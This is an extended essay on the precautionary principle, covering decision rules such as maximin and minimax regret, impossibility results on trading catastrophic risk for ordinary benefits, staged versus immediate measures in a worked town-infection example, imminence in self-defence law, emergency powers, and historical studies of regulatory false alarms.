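The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an example with the same structure from the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. A lake seems to be dying, and nobody fully understands why. The authorities could add large amounts of iron acetate, which would harm animals that drink the water. Some scientists think this would save the lake, some think the lake will recover anyway, and others think it will die regardless. Hansson gives the death of the lake a value of −12 and the harm to the animals −5.

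| Option | Iron acetate saves the lake | The lake recovers anyway | The lake dies anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add iron acetate | −5 | −5 | −17 |
| Do nothing | −12 | 0 | −12 |

(The encyclopedia prints the first −5 as 5, but this must be a misprint, because its figure of 7 for the regret of doing nothing is correct only with −5.)

The greatest regret from adding iron acetate is 5, and the greatest regret from doing nothing is 7, so minimax regret favours adding it. Maximin favours doing nothing, because its worst outcome is −12, compared with −17 for adding iron acetate.

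Hansson accepts maximin here. He thinks precaution means avoiding the worst outcomes, and that adding iron acetate could make things worse. Chisholm and Clarke prefer minimax regret because it gives some weight to the benefits lost by not acting. They also show that if the damage from not taking a precaution could be large enough, minimax regret can favour taking it even though it might not work.

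Chisholm and Clarke's view seems better in this case. Under maximin, the third group of scientists can block the treatment on their own, even if they are a small minority and the treatment would do almost no harm. But minimax regret also ignores how many scientists hold each opinion. In this example it favours the treatment whenever the death of the lake is more than twice as bad as the harm to the animals. That might be unwise if nearly all the scientists expected the lake to recover by itself.

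### Gardiner's conditions for maximin

Stephen Gardiner accepts that maximin is a bad general rule, and he limits it to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapts from John Rawls:

1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate would be extremely insecure.
2. The people deciding care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
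4. The outcomes are realistic, so only credible threats count.

Gardiner calls the result the Rawlsian Core Precautionary Principle. His everyday example is a homeowner who pays a small insurance premium to avoid losing everything in a fire, and cares much less about what else the money could have bought. He thinks the principle also fits climate change, where people mostly disagree about whether its conditions hold, including which outcomes are unacceptable.

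The conditions rule out using maximin to justify inaction in the town. Maximin can guarantee only that the loss will not exceed 1,000 units, and if that loss is unacceptable, there is no acceptable minimum to protect. The same is true of the lake if its death would be unacceptable.

Maximin is more plausible when the drastic measure is nearly certain to work. If a cordon would definitely stop the infection and isolation might not, the first, third and fourth conditions could all hold. The second would still be doubtful, because the residents of a sealed town would lose their work and contact with their families, and many would care about that a great deal.

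Gardiner's second condition protects people against some drastic measures, but it concerns what the people *deciding* care about. A national government could easily think the residents' losses were minor, so it should ask the residents.

### Trading catastrophic risk for ordinary goods

Most defenders of precaution would accept a slightly higher risk of catastrophe for a large enough benefit, but would refuse a much higher risk whatever the benefit. In 2006 the philosopher Martin Peterson argued that holding both views is incoherent.

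Peterson's argument, as Boyer-Kassem presents it, starts with a weak form of precaution. If two acts could cause equally bad catastrophes, neither negligibly unlikely, and one act is *sufficiently* more likely to do so, people should choose the other. Peterson adds a condition about trade-offs, that changes in the likelihood of ordinary outcomes can exactly balance some change in the likelihood of a catastrophe. He also assumes two standard principles of rational choice, that people can rank all their options consistently and that they do not prefer an option that turns out worse than another in some circumstances and better in none. Peterson proved that nobody can satisfy all these conditions, and he concluded that the precautionary principle cannot be a rule for choosing actions. He thinks it could still guide what people believe.

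Stefánsson (2018), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proves a stronger result. He keeps the requirement of *transitivity*, meaning that if option A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A must be at least as good as C.

The idea behind his proof is that small acceptable risks can add up to an unacceptable one. Suppose the council has sealed the town and is considering reopening it in stages. It would accept a small increase in the risk of an epidemic for a large enough benefit, but would never accept an increase of a full percentage point. Reopening the market raises the risk by a fifth of a point, and the benefit makes up for it. The same is true of the factory, the school, the railway station and the football ground. Once all five have reopened, the risk has risen by one point.

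Each stage was at least as good as the one before, so by transitivity the open town is at least as good as the sealed one. But the council's rule against large increases in risk implies that the sealed town is better. The proof requires only comparisons of likelihood, not exact percentages. Temkin's objection to McMahan's method involved a similar series of reasonable steps.

Stefánsson's version also answers an objection from Steel. Suppose officials can only rank the possible outcomes as excellent, good, poor or catastrophic, and the evidence for each as strong, weak or minimal. Steel doubted that they could say, except arbitrarily, which benefit would *exactly* balance a greater risk of catastrophe. Stefánsson's proof only requires a benefit at least large enough to make up for the risk. He thinks people accept such trade-offs in practice. Many support artificial intelligence research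 despite warnings that it could cause a catastrophe, because it might reduce traffic deaths and improve medical diagnoses.

A government could avoid this contradiction by setting a fixed limit on total risk. If the possible catastrophes were equally bad, it would then prefer any option below the limit to any option above it. Stefánsson shows that this rule is compatible with transitivity but has a different problem. A regulator might approve each of several farm chemicals because each one's risk is below the limit, and then have to reject them as a group because their combined risk is above it, even if the chemicals do not interact. To apply the rule safely, the regulator would have to consider every chemical that anyone might ever want to use.

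This problem seems less serious than a contradiction, because a regulator can reasonably limit the total risk and keep track of how much it has already allowed. Stefánsson concedes that defenders of precaution might accept the result, although he thinks it has serious practical drawbacks. Councils that approve exceptions to a cordon one at a time risk running into this problem.

### How defenders of precaution reply

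Boyer-Kassem rejects three of Peterson's assumptions, including the assumption that people know all the possible outcomes. When manufacturers started using chlorofluorocarbons in refrigerators and spray cans, for example, nobody had identified damage to the ozone layer as a risk. Many defenders of precaution think the precautionary principle is most important in such cases.

The second is the condition about trade-offs. If a catastrophe is so bad that no ordinary benefit could compensate for it, as Peterson's description suggests, people who want to avoid catastrophes should not accept trade-offs. On this view, Peterson has shown only that people who reject trade-offs can't also accept them.

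Boyer-Kassem's third objection is that Peterson's version of precaution compares only the most likely way each act could cause a catastrophe. To add numbers to Boyer-Kassem's example, suppose a team can repair a leaking nuclear plant in two ways. The first has a 10 percent chance of killing the team in a single type of accident. The second could kill the team in any of five types of accident, each with a 4 percent chance, for a total of 20 percent. Peterson's condition favours the second method because 4 is less than 10, although that method is twice as likely to kill the team.

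Stefánsson replies that the five accidents should count as one because they have the same result. He also restricts the condition to choices in which each option has only one possible catastrophe. A general principle that leads to a contradiction even in these simple cases would still have a serious problem. This answers the third objection well but leaves the second mostly unanswered.

Stewart (2025), in *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability*, tries to answer the first two. He does not assume transitivity, or that people can compare every pair of outcomes in likelihood or value. His condition about trade-offs requires only that, in at least one case, people may choose an option that is sufficiently more likely to cause a catastrophe. A rule that always forbids such options violates this condition.

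The assumptions are so weak that the result is nearly obvious. It confirms Boyer-Kassem's suspicion that precaution and trade-offs conflict directly. But it also makes his position harder to defend, because people who appeal to the difficulty of comparing lives with money must now deny that any such trade-off is acceptable.

Stewart replies that precaution against unknown outcomes is of little use without some idea of what could go wrong, though the list of possible outcomes may be vague and provisional. This seems right for a council that has to choose between isolation and a cordon, but it would not have helped anyone foresee the damage to the ozone layer.

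### Putting catastrophe first

Other defenders of precaution accept that they must reject these trade-offs. *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle* (Stefánsson, 2024) describes a model that Paul Bartha developed with Tyler DesRoches and later with Steel. People who use it choose the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and consider ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. The model is "lexical" because it works like alphabetical order, in which the second letter of a word matters only when the first letters are the same.

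The lexical model avoids Peterson's contradiction because under it no ordinary benefit can make up for a greater risk of catastrophe. But its results can be extreme. If the infection would be a catastrophe, the probability of catastrophe is 0.2 × p with isolation and 0.05 × p with sealing, so under this model the council should seal the town even if p is one in a billion. If sealing could backfire catastrophically, the council should seal only if b is less than 0.15 × p. The same condition applied when L became extremely large, so in the town the lexical model gives the same results as assuming that the harm from any catastrophe is unlimited.

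The preference for the less drastic measure then serves only to break ties. If isolation and sealing left exactly the same risk of catastrophe, the council should choose isolation. Otherwise, the harm of sealing would make no difference unless it was itself catastrophic.

Defenders of the model can extend it to cover more than one catastrophe. *Trade-offs and the precautionary principle* (2023), by Steel and Bartha, does this for governments that must divide resources between several catastrophic risks. Under the extended model, a government facing equally bad catastrophes that could happen together should minimise the expected number of them. A council facing a possible infection and a weak dam would then spend its money where it prevented the most catastrophes on average.

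The drastic measure might also be a moral catastrophe. Boyer-Kassem and Duchene (2023) discuss rules that barred men who had sex with men from donating blood because HIV was more common in that group. They ask whether the precautionary principle justifies this discrimination, and they offer a more general lexical model that can include "ethical catastrophes". Such a model could protect a minority from a measure that would reduce the risk to everyone else. But whoever uses it must decide which injustices are catastrophic, and that decision may determine whether the model permits the measure.

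Stefánsson argues that any lexical model of precaution faces a problem with thresholds. Suppose a government considers it catastrophic if a certain number of patients need intensive care. Its health experts agree that without a lockdown the number may come within one patient of the threshold but will not reach it, and the government decides that the economic benefits of staying open are worth it. Then an expert whom everyone considers unreliable predicts one more patient, which would reach the threshold. On a lexical model, if there is any chance that he is right, no economic benefit can now justify staying open. It is hard to believe that one patient could be so important.

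If the government says that the threshold is vague, it might approve a series of policies, each with one more patient and a larger economic benefit, until it reaches one that is clearly worse than the first. Its choices can form a cycle if it may choose either option when a case is unclear, and it may have no permissible option at all if it may choose neither.

Some catastrophes, such as human extinction, may have a sharper boundary, but their probability can still pose a problem. Before physicists started the Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics feared that it might create a black hole and destroy humanity. Courts dismissed their lawsuits, and a safety review by CERN, the laboratory that built the collider, found no danger. Stefánsson thinks the experiment was justified but doubts that anyone could be *absolutely* certain it was safe. On the lexical model, even the slightest increase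 in the risk of extinction would have ruled it out.

If CERN had ignored any probability of catastrophe below a precise limit, one more dissenting professor might have raised its estimate just above that limit and made the experiment impermissible, whatever its benefits. A vague limit would allow a series of small increases in probability that each seemed acceptable.

Bartha and DesRoches defend the lexical model partly because exact probabilities are often unavailable in a crisis. Stefánsson agrees that people might sometimes do better with it than by guessing at expected losses. In the town, the model and the expected-loss calculation both lead to sealing when L = 100,000 and p = 1 percent, because the extra protection from sealing is worth 150 units and the extra harm is only 18. But if p is 0.05 percent, the extra protection is worth only 7.5 units, less than the extra harm, and the council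 would still choose sealing under the lexical model. So the council needs at least a rough estimate of p to know whether it can safely use the model.

### Trade-offs first

Stewart suggests the reverse order: considering trade-offs first, then using precaution to choose between the remaining options. The council would use a range of probabilities it considers reasonable instead of a single value for p. It would keep only the options that have the lowest expected loss for at least one probability in the range. It would then find each remaining option's highest expected loss across the range and choose the option for which this is lowest.

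Suppose L is 1,000 and the doctors' estimates range from 0.1 to 5 percent. Sealing is never the best option in this range, so the council eliminates it. At 5 percent, the expected loss is 12 units with isolation and 50 with doing nothing, so the council isolates the sick. If the range extends to 20 percent, the council keeps all three options after the first step. At 20 percent, sealing has the lowest expected loss, so the council seals the town.

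This is a better compromise than the lexical model because a drastic measure must be expected to prevent more harm than it causes on at least one reasonable estimate. But since every option in this example becomes worse as p rises, the council always chooses the best option for the highest estimate. With a loss of 1,000 units, one doctor's estimate above 12 percent is enough to justify sealing the town, so the council has to decide carefully whose estimates to include.

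## Starting with mild measures and escalating

So far we have assumed that the council must choose once, on the evidence it has now. In practice it can often isolate the sick today, wait for the laboratory results, and seal the town next week if it has to. If it seals the town first, it can't give residents back the days they lose.

### What it is worth to keep a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed a choice of this kind, when to develop a natural area, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). People who preserve the area now can still develop it later, but once they develop it they can't restore it. If they expect to learn more about what the area is worth, preserving it has an extra benefit, because they can still act on what they learn. Economists call this benefit *option value*.

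Suppose a dam would be worth 10, and the wild valley it would flood is worth either 0 or 16, with equal probability. The valley is worth 8 on average, so a government that must decide today should build the dam. Now suppose a year of study would reveal the valley's true worth, and a dam built a year late would be worth 9. A government that waits has an even chance of ending up with a dam worth 9 or a valley worth 16, which is 12.5 on average. Waiting is therefore better than building today by 2.5, even for a government that doesn't mind risk. If the study could reveal nothing, the government would still build the dam after waiting, and would get 9 instead of 10.

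Sunstein rejects the strong precautionary principle but has proposed a narrower one for irreversible harm. Under this principle, when regulators are uncertain how likely such harm is or when it would happen, they should be willing to pay to keep their options open while they learn more. They should pay no more than keeping those options open is worth.

Sunstein points out that precautions can be irreversible too. A government that cuts emissions may have to close mines and pay for new power stations, and it can't recover that money if warming turns out to be mild. Cutting emissions and waiting therefore both have option value. The government has to consider how likely it is to regret each choice and how much it would lose by being stuck with it.

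According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Resnik judges how serious a threat is partly by how reversible the damage would be. Similarly, a measure is more drastic if it is harder to undo.

### Isolating first and sealing later

In the one-stage model, with a 20 percent chance of infection and a possible loss of 1,000 units, sealing the town had an expected loss of 30 units, compared with 42 for isolation. A council that could choose only once would therefore seal the town.

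Now suppose the council can isolate the sick, run tests, and seal the town only if the tests confirm an infection. Isolation adds 2 units of loss whatever happens. If there is an infection, the cordon adds 20 units, and the remaining 5 percent chance of losing 1,000 adds an expected 50. These two add up to 70, so with a 20 percent chance of infection, the expected loss is 2 + 0.2 × 70 = 16 units.

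This is about half the expected loss from sealing the town immediately. The residents are as well protected against a real infection, and the council spares them an unnecessary cordon in the other 80 percent of cases.

The calculation assumes that the test results arrive in time. Let d be the chance, given a real infection, that they come too late for a cordon to help, leaving the town protected only by isolation. The loss in that case is 200 units instead of 70, which raises the expected loss of the staged plan to 16 + 26d. If d is above about 54 percent, sealing the town immediately has a lower expected loss.

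A test that wrongly clears the town does the same damage as a late one, so d should include that possibility. If the test wrongly reports an infection, the council seals the town unnecessarily, as it would have done by sealing it at the start.

With a possible loss of 100,000 units, the council has to be much surer of its timing. Waiting still saves 14 units on average, because an unnecessary cordon does no more harm than before, but the town now loses far more if the cordon comes too late.

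| Chance of infection | Possible loss | Seal immediately | Staged plan, never late | Staged plan is worse once d is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1,000 | 30 | 16 | 54 percent |
| 20 percent | 100,000 | 1,020 | 1,006 | 0.5 percent |
| 1 percent | 100,000 | 70 | 52 | 12 percent |

In the bottom row, a very large possible loss seemed to justify a cordon even though infection was unlikely. The council should still start with isolation if it can wait for tests and has at least an 88 percent chance of getting the right answer in time. The size of the possible loss is a much weaker argument for imposing a cordon immediately when the council can still impose one later.

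### Whether the warning comes in time

Starting with mild measures is right when the warning signs arrive early enough to act on, but it is dangerous when the harm grows fast or the chance to act disappears.

Suppose three people in the town are infected and the number doubles every three days. There are six cases after three days, 24 after nine and 48 after twelve, so an isolation ward with 20 beds is too small by the ninth day. The evidence has improved by then, but both measures have become less effective, because the nurses can no longer isolate everyone who is ill and infected people may have left the town. The model above understates the harm of delay, since it assumes that isolation works equally well however long the council waits.

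A slow threat can also leave little time. Much of the carbon dioxide that people emit stays in the air for centuries, so a government that waited for the worst effects of warming could no longer prevent them by cutting emissions. The disaster's speed therefore matters less than whether a clear sign of it appears while the stronger measure would still work.

Many governments escalated their measures during the first wave of COVID-19. Rainey and Giubilini's *Return to Status Quo Ante* cites Oxford researchers who scored the stringency of each government's response from 0 to 100, and notes that the scores tended to rise as cases multiplied. But the number of cases is a late signal, because people who test positive today caught the virus days ago. A council that plans to escalate should choose an earlier signal, such as a single infection that nobody can trace to a known patient, and should choose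 it in advance so that it doesn't spend crucial days arguing about whether things are bad enough.

The council can get the warning sooner by testing for the threat. Option value depends on learning something, so a measure that reveals whether the threat is real creates some of its own value. This is a good reason to accept Alan Randall's view that a remedy needs less evidence behind it if it will produce evidence. In the town, with a 20 percent chance of a 1,000-unit loss, timely tests reduce the expected loss from 30 units to 16, so the council should be willing to spend up to 14 units on them. A regulator who allows a new crop only on fenced test plots also limits the damage it can do and finds out whether it does any.

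Mild measures don't always produce evidence, though. If the doctors gave everyone antibiotics before taking blood samples, the bacteria might be harder to identify. But a cordon could produce plenty of evidence if the council tested the people inside it.

### Last resort

People often say that a drastic measure should be a last resort. They may mean that officials must first *try* every milder measure and see it fail, which takes time. Or they may mean that officials must *judge* every milder measure to be inadequate, which may take very little time.

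Last resort is more sensibly read as the necessity requirement applied to the options available now. If the council had to try everything else first, it might spend a week on posters about washing hands and another on voluntary isolation before it could order anyone to stay in a ward. This would be absurd if the doctors already knew that posters don't stop such infections.

Under international law, the United Nations Security Council may authorise force when measures short of it have proved inadequate or when it determines that they would be, as Thomas Oakley explains in *Through the Looking Glass*. Oakley, a lawyer in the United States Army, includes the same choice in his own test for national self-defence, which requires that alternatives to force "must fail or must be deemed impracticable".

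Trying a milder measure first can still be worthwhile. The judgment that it won't work is a forecast, and officials who already favour the harsher measure may reach it too easily. Rainey and Giubilini report that the British government first asked people to avoid certain kinds of contact and moved to coercion when that didn't work. After that, it was harder to claim that requests alone would have been enough, but the virus had kept spreading in the meantime.

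Officials should try the milder measure first if its failure would show quickly and do little damage, and otherwise rely on their best judgment. They can also prepare the harsher measure while they try the milder one. For example, a council could plan a cordon during the first week of isolation and arrange for dialysis patients to pass through the cordon. These preparations would harm almost nobody and reduce the chance that a cordon would come too late.

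### Imminence

In the ethics and law of self-defence, the question of timing is usually whether an attack is *imminent*, meaning just about to happen. The standard legal example dates from 1837, when Canadian rebels occupied an island in the Niagara River and received men and supplies from New York on the ship *Caroline*. British soldiers crossed into the United States at night, set fire to the ship, and sent it over Niagara Falls. Daniel Webster, the American Secretary of State, replied in 1841 that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment of deliberation".

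Many lawyers treat this as a rule that the attack must be imminent. Oakley thinks they have misread Webster, and that the test is whether the defender needs to act now. A border skirmish may be imminent without endangering the country, while the only chance to stop a much worse attack may come long before it. Oakley approves of a proposal by the legal scholar Yoram Dinstein that a state may strike first once its enemy has committed itself to an attack in an apparently irrevocable way. Until then the enemy can still change its mind, and a first strike would remove that chance. But the defender's last chance to act may come before the attacker's point of no return, and Dinstein's rule would then forbid the defender from acting in time.

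Oakley uses North Korea as an example of how waiting can help. In February 2018 John Bolton, who soon became the American national security adviser, argued that the United States could lawfully strike North Korea because the threat was imminent. High-level talks followed within months, and Oakley concludes that diplomacy had at least delayed any need for force. Trying talks first kept both options open, whereas a strike would have ended diplomacy. But the delay has also given North Korea time to continue developing its weapons.

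Richard Rosen makes a similar argument about individuals. In his view, the law requires imminence only because, until an attack is near, nobody can be sure that force is necessary. He argues that necessity should take priority if the two requirements conflict.

Steinhoff (2015), in *Self-Defense and Imminence*, argues that necessity can't replace imminence, because what counts as necessary depends on whether the attack is imminent. Under the permissive German rule for imminent attacks, a defender need not accept even a slightly greater risk to spare the attacker. Force against a more distant threat may still be justified under the German category of "justifying defensive emergency", but the defender must then do more to spare the person who poses the threat. Steinhoff thinks that person is permitted to fight back.

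Steinhoff compares two would-be murderers. Carl shouts "Die, pig!" and points a gun at you from seven steps away. Dave has bought a gun and plans to kill you in two weeks, but has gone to bed. In both cases, shooting the man would almost certainly save you, while a milder measure would have a 90 percent chance of saving you. You could taser Carl, or lock Dave up until the authorities arrive. Steinhoff thinks you may shoot Carl, but that you should accept some extra risk to avoid shooting Dave, perhaps 2 or 5 percentage points, though he grants that 10 may be too much to ask.

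Steinhoff gives several reasons for treating distant threats differently from imminent ones. People who plan a murder weeks ahead often think better of it, whereas somebody who has drawn a gun rarely does. A distant threat also usually leaves more time for milder means, such as calling the police. And a person facing a gun can't be expected to work out small differences in probability. A strict rule for distant threats also protects innocent people who only look like future murderers, and makes two sides who fear each other less likely to attack pre-emptively.

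These are good reasons, but most of them are about how likely the threat is and what else might stop it. Rosen could accept them all and still say that imminence matters only as a sign of something else. Another pair of Steinhoff's cases doesn't show that imminence matters in itself either, because the cases differ in more than timing. Albert, acting under a villain's threat, is about to fire a revolver at your head with one of its ten chambers loaded. Benjamin has a brain implant that, because he briefly intended a murder, has a 10 percent chance of making him kill somebody in a few weeks. Steinhoff thinks you may kill Albert but not Benjamin, even if nothing else would stop either of them. The probability of a death is the same in both cases, so it can't explain the different verdicts. But timing may not explain them either, because Albert is deliberately putting you at risk and Benjamin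 is not, as Steinhoff himself emphasises.

His best argument is that people under pressure need a rule they can follow, based on what is usually true of near and distant threats. This applies less to a council with a laboratory and several days to think. For governments, the more important advantage of an imminence requirement is that outsiders can check whether it has been met. Under Steinhoff's version, the attacker must have shown an intention to attack immediately, and a state that is about to attack often has to move troops or prepare missiles. In response to worries about abuse, Oakley argues that a state willing to invent a necessity could also invent an imminent threat. That is true, but a claim about visible preparations is easier to disprove than a claim that this was the last good moment to act.

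Steinhoff's point about milder means applies to the town and favours acting early, although the part of the case about intentions doesn't apply, because an infection has none. The council may be able to stop three infections by isolating three people. If it waits until an epidemic is imminent, a cordon may be the only measure left.

### Starting with a drastic measure that can be lifted

Rainey and Giubilini reject gradual escalation in a pandemic and think strict measures are justified from the start, because early restrictions protect life and basic healthcare, which people need to enjoy any other freedom. A quick and extensive shutdown also gives the public a clear message and doesn't leave politicians time to debate the nature of liberty while the virus spreads.

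However, they require the government to plan from the start to restore the ordinary rights it suspends, because it suspends them to protect the way of life that includes them. It may not use the emergency to bring in lasting changes, even good ones. If people come to like an emergency policy such as a basic income, they should adopt it later through ordinary politics.

The town example shows how much this condition matters. Suppose again that the chance of infection is 20 percent and the possible loss is 1,000 units. The council seals the town immediately, gets reliable test results after three days and, if there is no infection, lifts the cordon then instead of after three weeks. If the harm of the cordon builds up evenly, a false alarm does about 3 units of harm instead of 20. The expected loss falls from 30 units to about 16.3, only slightly more than the 16 for starting with isolation.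 If the chance of being late is more than about 1 percent, starting with the cordon is better.

If officials can actually reverse a drastic measure, starting with it is a serious alternative to starting with a mild one, especially against a fast-moving threat. But the harm from a cordon may not build up evenly, and lifting it early doesn't undo the harm it did on the first day.

Rainey and Giubilini say there would be no way to know if a lockdown was needless, because a successful lockdown also looks needless afterwards and, they think, differences between countries make comparisons unhelpful. This is a problem for their own position, because if it were always true, officials would never know when they could safely stop. In the town, the tests solve this problem because they can show whether there is an infection even while the cordon is in place. This is another reason to demand that drastic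 measures produce evidence.

Rainey and Giubilini propose an emergency power committee, separate from the executive, to keep a government from holding on to its powers. Parliament or another ordinary political body would set it up at the start of the emergency, and the courts, the statistics office and the press would watch over it. Nobody would have a duty to obey the committee once the emergency had passed. This could stop a government from extending its own powers, but somebody still has to decide when the emergency is over, and Rainey and Giubilini don't give a test for that.

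### Powers that outlast the threat

Critics of emergency measures often object that temporary powers tend to become permanent, and some have. After bombs killed 21 people in Birmingham in 1974, the British Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act, then renewed or replaced its provisions until it passed a permanent law in 2000. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, during the hostage crisis. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but later presidents renewed the emergency for decades. France ended its state of emergency two years after the Paris attacks of 2015, but it first moved some of the emergency powers into ordinary law.

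COVID-19 restrictions are evidence on the other side. They were among the most drastic that democracies had imposed in peacetime, yet governments lifted their stay-at-home orders, and most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act 2020 expired within about two years. Some emergency measures did last because people found them useful. English courts held many more hearings by video during the pandemic, and in 2022 Parliament made wider use of video hearings permanent. Rainey and Giubilini would allow this kind of change because it went through ordinary politics.

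A few examples can't show how often temporary powers persist, and people are more likely to remember the ones that did. But whether they persist may depend on who bears the burden. A lockdown restricts nearly everyone, so a government that keeps it too long will face complaints from most of its voters. Anti-terrorism powers and sanctions mainly affect people with few votes or little public sympathy. If this explanation is right, a cordon around one small town could be harder to end than a national lockdown, even though it does much less harm in total.

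The risk that a drastic measure will outlast its need strengthens the case for starting mild. Suppose there is an even chance that the council will keep the cordon for the full three weeks even after the tests find no infection. The expected loss from sealing the town first then rises from about 16 to 23 units, and starting with isolation is better unless the chance of being late is above 27 percent. When the threatened loss is 100,000 units, though, the same risk hardly matters, because a few wasted weeks are a small loss compared with a late response.

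An expiry date helps because a measure then ends unless officials renew it, so residents don't have to act to end it. But an expiry date isn't enough by itself. The British terrorism provisions and the American emergency over Iran both needed regular renewal, and officials renewed both for decades. The council could also announce in advance what would end the cordon, such as negative tests for all the patients and everyone they had met. It could still extend the cordon after such a result, but it would have to tell the residents what new evidence had changed its mind.

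## What the record shows about false alarms and missed warnings

The council's best choice in the town depended on how likely an infection was, how well each measure worked and how soon the test results would arrive. History might help with such estimates. If officials usually act against threats that aren't real, they have more reason to start with mild measures, and if they usually act too late, they have more reason to start early. Both sides of the debate about precaution appeal to history, but critics choose products that governments restricted for no good reason, while defenders choose dangers, such as asbestos, that governments ignored for decades.

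### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

All the case studies in the first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) were about missed threats. The editors had asked industry representatives for examples of unnecessary precautions, but received none they considered suitable.

For *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (2007), Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed people from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them in a handful of publications.

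The study counted a case as a genuine false alarm if authorities had taken measures against a suspected risk and later evidence showed with at least "high confidence" (67 percent or more) that the activity did not pose that risk. Bans, restrictions and warning labels all counted as measures, but a decision to study the risk further did not. The researchers consulted international scientific reviews where these existed, then national reviews, then journal articles. If experts disagreed and nobody had a good explanation for the disagreement, the researchers usually did not accept the case as a false alarm.

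In 2013, Hansen and Tickner updated the work for the European Environment Agency in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, which lists every case with its category.

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
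| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Acid rain is a real risk in their classification because it damaged high-altitude forests in the eastern United States. Critics had said it posed little or no threat to American forests. A critic's definition of risk is "too narrow" if it covers only one danger, such as a reactor accident, and leaves out others, such as nuclear waste. In a risk-risk trade-off, a measure against one danger creates another.

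Hansen and colleagues conclude that worries about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against the precautionary principle, which goes further than their evidence. Only 4 of the 88 cases, or about 5 percent, were false alarms. But the 88 cases are all accusations of overreaction, so this figure doesn't measure how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. The study mainly tests how reliable the accusers are, and they did poorly, since almost a third of their supposed false alarms were real risks. However, 32 cases are undecided, and if all of them turned out to be harmless activities that governments had regulated, there would be 36 false alarms instead of 4.

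The definition also leaves out some of the harm false alarms cause. No health agency restricted the MMR vaccine, so the autism scare doesn't count, even though many British parents stopped vaccinating their children.

A measure that creates a new danger may be a bad choice even if the original danger was real. The American regulation of nitrites in bacon is a good example of choosing a milder measure. In the 1970s scientists found that nitrites, which prevent botulism in bacon and ham, can form cancer-causing chemicals in the body. American officials considered a ban, but no other preservative did everything that nitrites did. In 1978 they instead required bacon producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar chemical, which blocks the harmful reaction. Within a year of a new monitoring programme starting, nearly all bacon had no detectable trace of the cancer-causing chemicals.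 A ban would have removed the nitrites more completely but might have caused deaths from botulism.

### Did the study count uncertain risks as real?

In *Regulatory False Positives*, published the same year as the original study, Cox (2007) approved of testing how often precaution goes wrong but objected to how Hansen and colleagues had done it. He argued that they had labelled many risks "real" without evidence of actual or potential harm. For example, they sometimes treated a regulator's deliberately pessimistic assumption as a measurement, or a statistical association as a known cause. They also took children's assumed exposure to contaminated soil as evidence that the feared risk from dioxin was real. By these criteria, Cox wrote, even a nonexistent risk could be classed as "real", which might explain why they found so few false alarms.

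Some of the classifications look doubtful. The list of real risks includes monosodium glutamate, a flavouring that the US Food and Drug Administration regards as generally safe. Hansen and Tickner later conceded that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently, because reading the scientific literature involves judgment. But they said their method was transparent enough for others to repeat, and that with so many cases they were still confident that genuine false alarms were few.

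Cox's objection weakens the claim that almost a third of the alleged false alarms were real risks more than it weakens the count of four false alarms. Failing to show that a risk is real doesn't show that it is absent, so most of the cases he disputes would probably move to "the jury is still out" rather than to "false alarm".

A bigger problem is that false alarms are hard to confirm by this standard. Ruling out a harm may take decades of studies, while finding one takes a single good study. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the International Agency for Research on Cancer had classified only one substance as probably not carcinogenic to humans. A ban can make ruling out a harm even harder, because researchers can no longer observe whether a product harms people once they stop using it. Confirmed false alarms would therefore be rare even if actual false alarms were common.

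### What the four false alarms cost

The four cases were a warning label on saccharin, restrictions on food irradiation, a plan to plant extra corn, and mass vaccination against swine flu.

In 1977 the FDA proposed banning saccharin because researchers had found that it caused bladder cancer in rats. Congress blocked the ban and required a warning label instead. Most scientists now think that saccharin causes cancer in rats by a mechanism that doesn't operate in people. The label presumably worried some consumers and cost manufacturers some sales, but anyone who wanted saccharin could still buy it. The requirement was mild and easy to reverse, but Congress didn't drop it until 2000, 23 years later.

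Food irradiation kills bacteria and insects. In 1968 the FDA withdrew its permission to irradiate canned bacon, after studies in which animals that ate irradiated food had fewer surviving offspring. It was also slow to approve other uses. In 1981 a World Health Organization review found that food irradiated at normal doses was safe to eat. The American government estimated that irradiating 10 percent of poultry could have saved up to $50 million a year. Hansen and Tickner think the restrictions had little effect on consumers because better hygiene could achieve the same result. They underestimate the effect, since hygiene protects people only where food companies practise it. But many consumers didn't want irradiated food, so the FDA was responsible for only part of the loss.

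The corn case was only partly a false alarm. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture expected Southern corn leaf blight, a fungal disease, to destroy much of the harvest, as it had the year before, so it arranged for farmers to plant more corn. The blight returned but did much less damage, probably because the weather was different. Hansen and Tickner found too little literature to work out what the mistake cost.

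They also list some benefits of false alarms. The saccharin scare encouraged companies to develop other sweeteners, and the swine flu programme left the country with a national system for monitoring disease. These benefits are real, but governments can usually pay for research and monitoring without first acting on a false alarm.

### Swine flu in 1976

The vaccination programme was the only one of the four that killed people. In January 1976 twelve soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The strain resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed tens of millions of people. Every previous new strain had caused a major epidemic, typically with a few cases at the end of one flu season and many more in the next.

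In March President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole population, about 200 million people. "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution," he said. Two studies soon suggested that the virus was fairly harmless, but the government went ahead with the plan. In one of the studies, British researchers infected six volunteers, of whom four developed minor symptoms.

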